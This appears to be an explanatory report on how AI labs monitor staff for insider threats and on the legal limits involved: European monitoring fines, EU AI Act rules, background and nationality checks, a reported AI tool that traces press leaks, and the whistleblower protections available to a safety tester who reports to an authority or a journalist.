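France's data protection regulator, CNIL, has fined large and small employers for how they monitored staff. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for using software that logged any pause in typing or mouse movement longer than a set time of 3 to 15 minutes, and for constantly filming staff with sound (Lewis Silkin's *Property watch*, 2025). It also fined the Paris department store Samaritaine €100,000 over hidden cameras that recorded conversations, which it considered unnecessary for preventing theft (datenschutz notizen's *CNIL fines Samaritaine €100,000 for hidden cameras*). In 2025 it penalised 16 organisations for filming staff unlawfully (CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures*, 2026).

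The biggest case shows that courts may allow more than regulators do. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) reports that the regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million. Workers' handheld scanners recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, shorter interruptions, and any item scanned within 1.25 seconds of the last. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that in December 2025 France's highest administrative court found all three measures lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. The main remaining violation was that Amazon kept every worker's indicators for 31 days without showing that it needed them that long.

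That part of the ruling matters to a lab because Google needed 19 months of logs to uncover Ding's first uploads. An investigator may well need last year's download records, even though a supervisor deciding whom to reassign doesn't need last month's scans. In 2021, CNIL advised keeping security logs for six months to a year, or longer if the organisation can justify it. A lab that wants to keep them for two years should write down the reason, store the logs apart from anything managers use to judge performance, and restrict who can search them.

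### What the EU AI Act adds

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software that detects resentment in people's voices or faces during meetings, which a lab might want because CISA lists grievance among the motives of malicious insiders. The safety exception doesn't apply, because the European Commission's guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, and exclude protecting property against theft. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

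The ban covers only software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. Software that looks for anger in the words of chat messages is not covered, though the GDPR and the Bărbulescu criteria still apply.

The Act also classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or performance as high-risk. Employers that use such a system must assign someone to supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before switching it on. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will not apply to a system already lawfully on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly.

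It isn't settled whether a tool that looks for thieves "evaluates behaviour" in this sense. A tool that scores every employee for risk probably does, but one that blocks everyone's uploads to unapproved websites probably doesn't.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise a system when one company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A lab that monitors its European staff with its own chatbot could therefore answer to the same regulator that oversees its models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the powers the office gained over those models in August 2026 also cover banned practices.

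### Background checks, foreign contacts and nationality

A US employer that hires a firm to check an applicant's background must disclose the check in a separate document and get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. California employers generally can't ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional offer. Federal law bans most private employers from using lie detectors, except in limited cases such as investigating a specific theft. In the EU, an employer may process criminal records only where national or EU law allows it, so the checks a lab can run may vary by country.

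These checks happen mostly at hiring, and most known insiders turned hostile later. A lab can also ask staff to report certain contacts, as the US government requires of people with security clearances. It makes more sense to ask everyone to report outside jobs, payments, and requests for unpublished work, whatever country they come from, than to base the rule on foreign contacts. A rule covering only foreign governments would miss a case like Ding's, because a startup recruited him, and one covering every foreigner would produce more reports of conference conversations than the security team could handle.

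The argument for considering nationality is that a government can threaten people who have no wish to betray anyone. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government may face threats against them that a colleague from Ohio probably won't. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work. RAND lists extortion among the ways to obtain model weights, so a lab that ignored the risk would be negligent.

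Nationality is a poor guide to who might be pressured through relatives abroad. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is exposed to that pressure, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California may not be. Nationality also doesn't predict greed, which led the American-born officials Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen to sell secrets to Moscow. Because insiders are so rare, almost everyone a nationality rule excluded would be innocent. These are reasons not to screen staff by passport, but they aren't reasons against asking staff about the pressure itself.

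US law sets a similar limit. An employer may not refuse to hire or promote people because of their national origin. A separate immigration law bars it from preferring US citizens over refugees or most people who recently received green cards, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Export controls complicate this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. An employer may therefore have to ask about citizenship to find out whether it needs a licence, but it can't use the answer as a reason to hire only citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over combining its export checks with its checks on permission to work and demanding unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

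Questions about relatives abroad are harder, because even if a lab asked every employee, immigrants would bear nearly all the consequences. When a neutral rule excludes far more people of one national origin, US law allows it only if the job requires it. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing cases over such rules since 2025, but employees can still sue. The risk is smaller if the lab asks only the few people with access to the weights and uses the answers to offer help. An engineer whose parent is threatened is much more likely to report it if they won't lose their job for doing so.

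### The ChatGPT that traces leaks

In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to find out who talks to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool then identifies the files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

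The report cites one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method is plausible, since any assistant that can search a company's files could do the same. OpenAI would also have plenty of records to search. Former employees interviewed by Palazzolo for *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* said that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly discusses work on Slack.

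Suppose an article contains three internal facts, from channels open to 300, 200 and 80 of a lab's 3,000 staff. If channel memberships were unrelated, an average of 0.5 people would belong to all three (3,000 × 0.1 × 0.067 × 0.027), so a tool that returned a single name would seem to have found the source. In practice the same teams join the same channels, so 40 people might belong to all three. The source may not be among them, because staff also share information in conversation.

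A lab has good reasons to trace some leaks, since an article can give rivals an unpublished method as easily as an email can. But the tool works on any text. If a regulator's letter to the lab quoted an internal safety test, the security team could paste in the letter and get a list of people who might have reported the test.

Leaks and safety warnings are also hard to tell apart. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2023 security memo, over an alleged leak. He has said that the item was a planning document on safety, which he sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing sensitive details. He has also said that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sharing the memo with the board. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI told The New York Times his dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

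### One safety document, two recipients

Suppose a tester at a California lab finds that the lab's newest model gives expert help with making a dangerous virus, but the lab's public report says its tests found no such ability. The tester sends the internal results to the state's attorney general on 1 March and to a journalist on 15 March. The lab dismisses the tester on 1 April.

#### California's SB 53

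California Labor Code *§ 1107.1* (2025) contains SB 53's whistleblower protections. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the risk or violation exists. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the tester fits that description well.

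The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A virus could meet that threshold, but the tester has a simpler argument. Large developers break SB 53 if they publish materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that this also covers staff outside the safety team.

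Neither law protects the email to the journalist, and its main effect may be to weaken the protection for the report to the attorney general. If the tester shows that this report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The lab will say that it dismisses anyone who gives confidential files to the press. That defence is strong if the lab has always done so, but would be harder to win with if it has overlooked leaks that favoured it.

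The tester could sue for damages and legal fees, and ask a judge to order the lab to reinstate them while the case continues. The state's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. Contractors get none of this protection, although early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The institute says outside evaluators are also excluded, even though labs rely on them to find this kind of problem.

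#### The EU Whistleblower Directive

If the same tester worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, the EU Whistleblower Directive would apply. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. The tester could use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning the tester's identity.

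The directive also protects disclosures to the press, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the authority took no appropriate action in time. The AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), so two weeks is far too early for that. The tester could still go to the press sooner with reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authority was unlikely to deal with the problem effectively. A model already on sale might count as an imminent danger, but an unreleased one probably wouldn't unless the lab was about to launch it.

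Staff in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool. But AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers, says protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law.

#### Immunity in US trade-secret law

Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade-secret claims and prosecution when they disclose a secret in confidence to a US government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. It would apply to the tester's first email, because the test results suggest that the lab's public report was false.

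It wouldn't protect a report to the European AI Office, which isn't a US government body, or a report of a danger that broke no law. It doesn't cover the journalist or stop the lab from dismissing anyone. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files that the tester had no permission to open.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer, saying he wanted to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because the employee hadn't yet shown what he took or how he meant to use it. The tester would be safer taking only the documents needed to support the report.

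#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report dangers from AI or violations of federal law. It would also cover reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let a foreign party acquire advanced AI technology (US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). That would help staff who warn that their own lab is vulnerable to theft, as some at OpenAI did for years. It wouldn't protect staff who email a journalist. A letter from 22 groups backed the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but the latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

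| Law | Report to the authority | Copy to the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law | Protects the job, for employees only | No protection |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for contracts under EU law | Protects the job, including contractors' work | Protected only if the authority fails to act or the danger is urgent |
| US trade-secret immunity | Protects against trade-secret claims but not dismissal | No protection |
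| Federal bill | Would protect the job | No protection |

### Safeguards for whistleblowers

Laws against retaliation help whistleblowers after a lab has identified and punished them. Anonymity protects them earlier, but leak-tracing tools threaten it. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a new executive. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. Those regulators had specific powers over banks and their executives. SB 53 requires large AI labs to offer an anonymous reporting channel but doesn't expressly forbid them to try to identify the people who use it.

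A lab can adopt rules of its own:

- **A separate reporting channel.** An outside company should run it, on servers that the lab's search tools and administrators can't reach. Staff should use it from their own phones, because a managed laptop records which sites they visit.
- **A legal check before any search.** A lawyer outside the security team should ask whether the disclosure could be a protected report. If the text came from a regulator, the answer should normally be that nobody searches for its source.
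- **Few people with permission to search.** Two people should approve each search, and neither should work for an executive whom the leaked material criticises.
- **Documents before names.** The tool should first show which files match the article. Investigators should need a second approval to see who opened them.
- **A log of every search.** It should record who searched, what text they entered and why, and the people who run searches should be unable to edit it. Someone independent, such as a board member, should review it every few months.
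- **Limits on use.** The lab should delete the names of people it has cleared, and keep the results out of performance reviews.

These rules would slow down an investigation by a day or two. That delay would be dangerous during a theft, when the security team needs to block an account within minutes, so the rules should let the team block the account first and ask for approval afterwards. Investigating a leak that is already in a newspaper can wait for a lawyer. The separate channel creates little risk of theft if it can send files only to the people who handle reports.

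The lab would still have to trust its own people to follow the rules, and its staff would have to believe that they did. The lab could publish the number of searches each year and let an outside auditor check that number against the log. Staff who think the security team also looks for critics will be slower to report a real thief to it.
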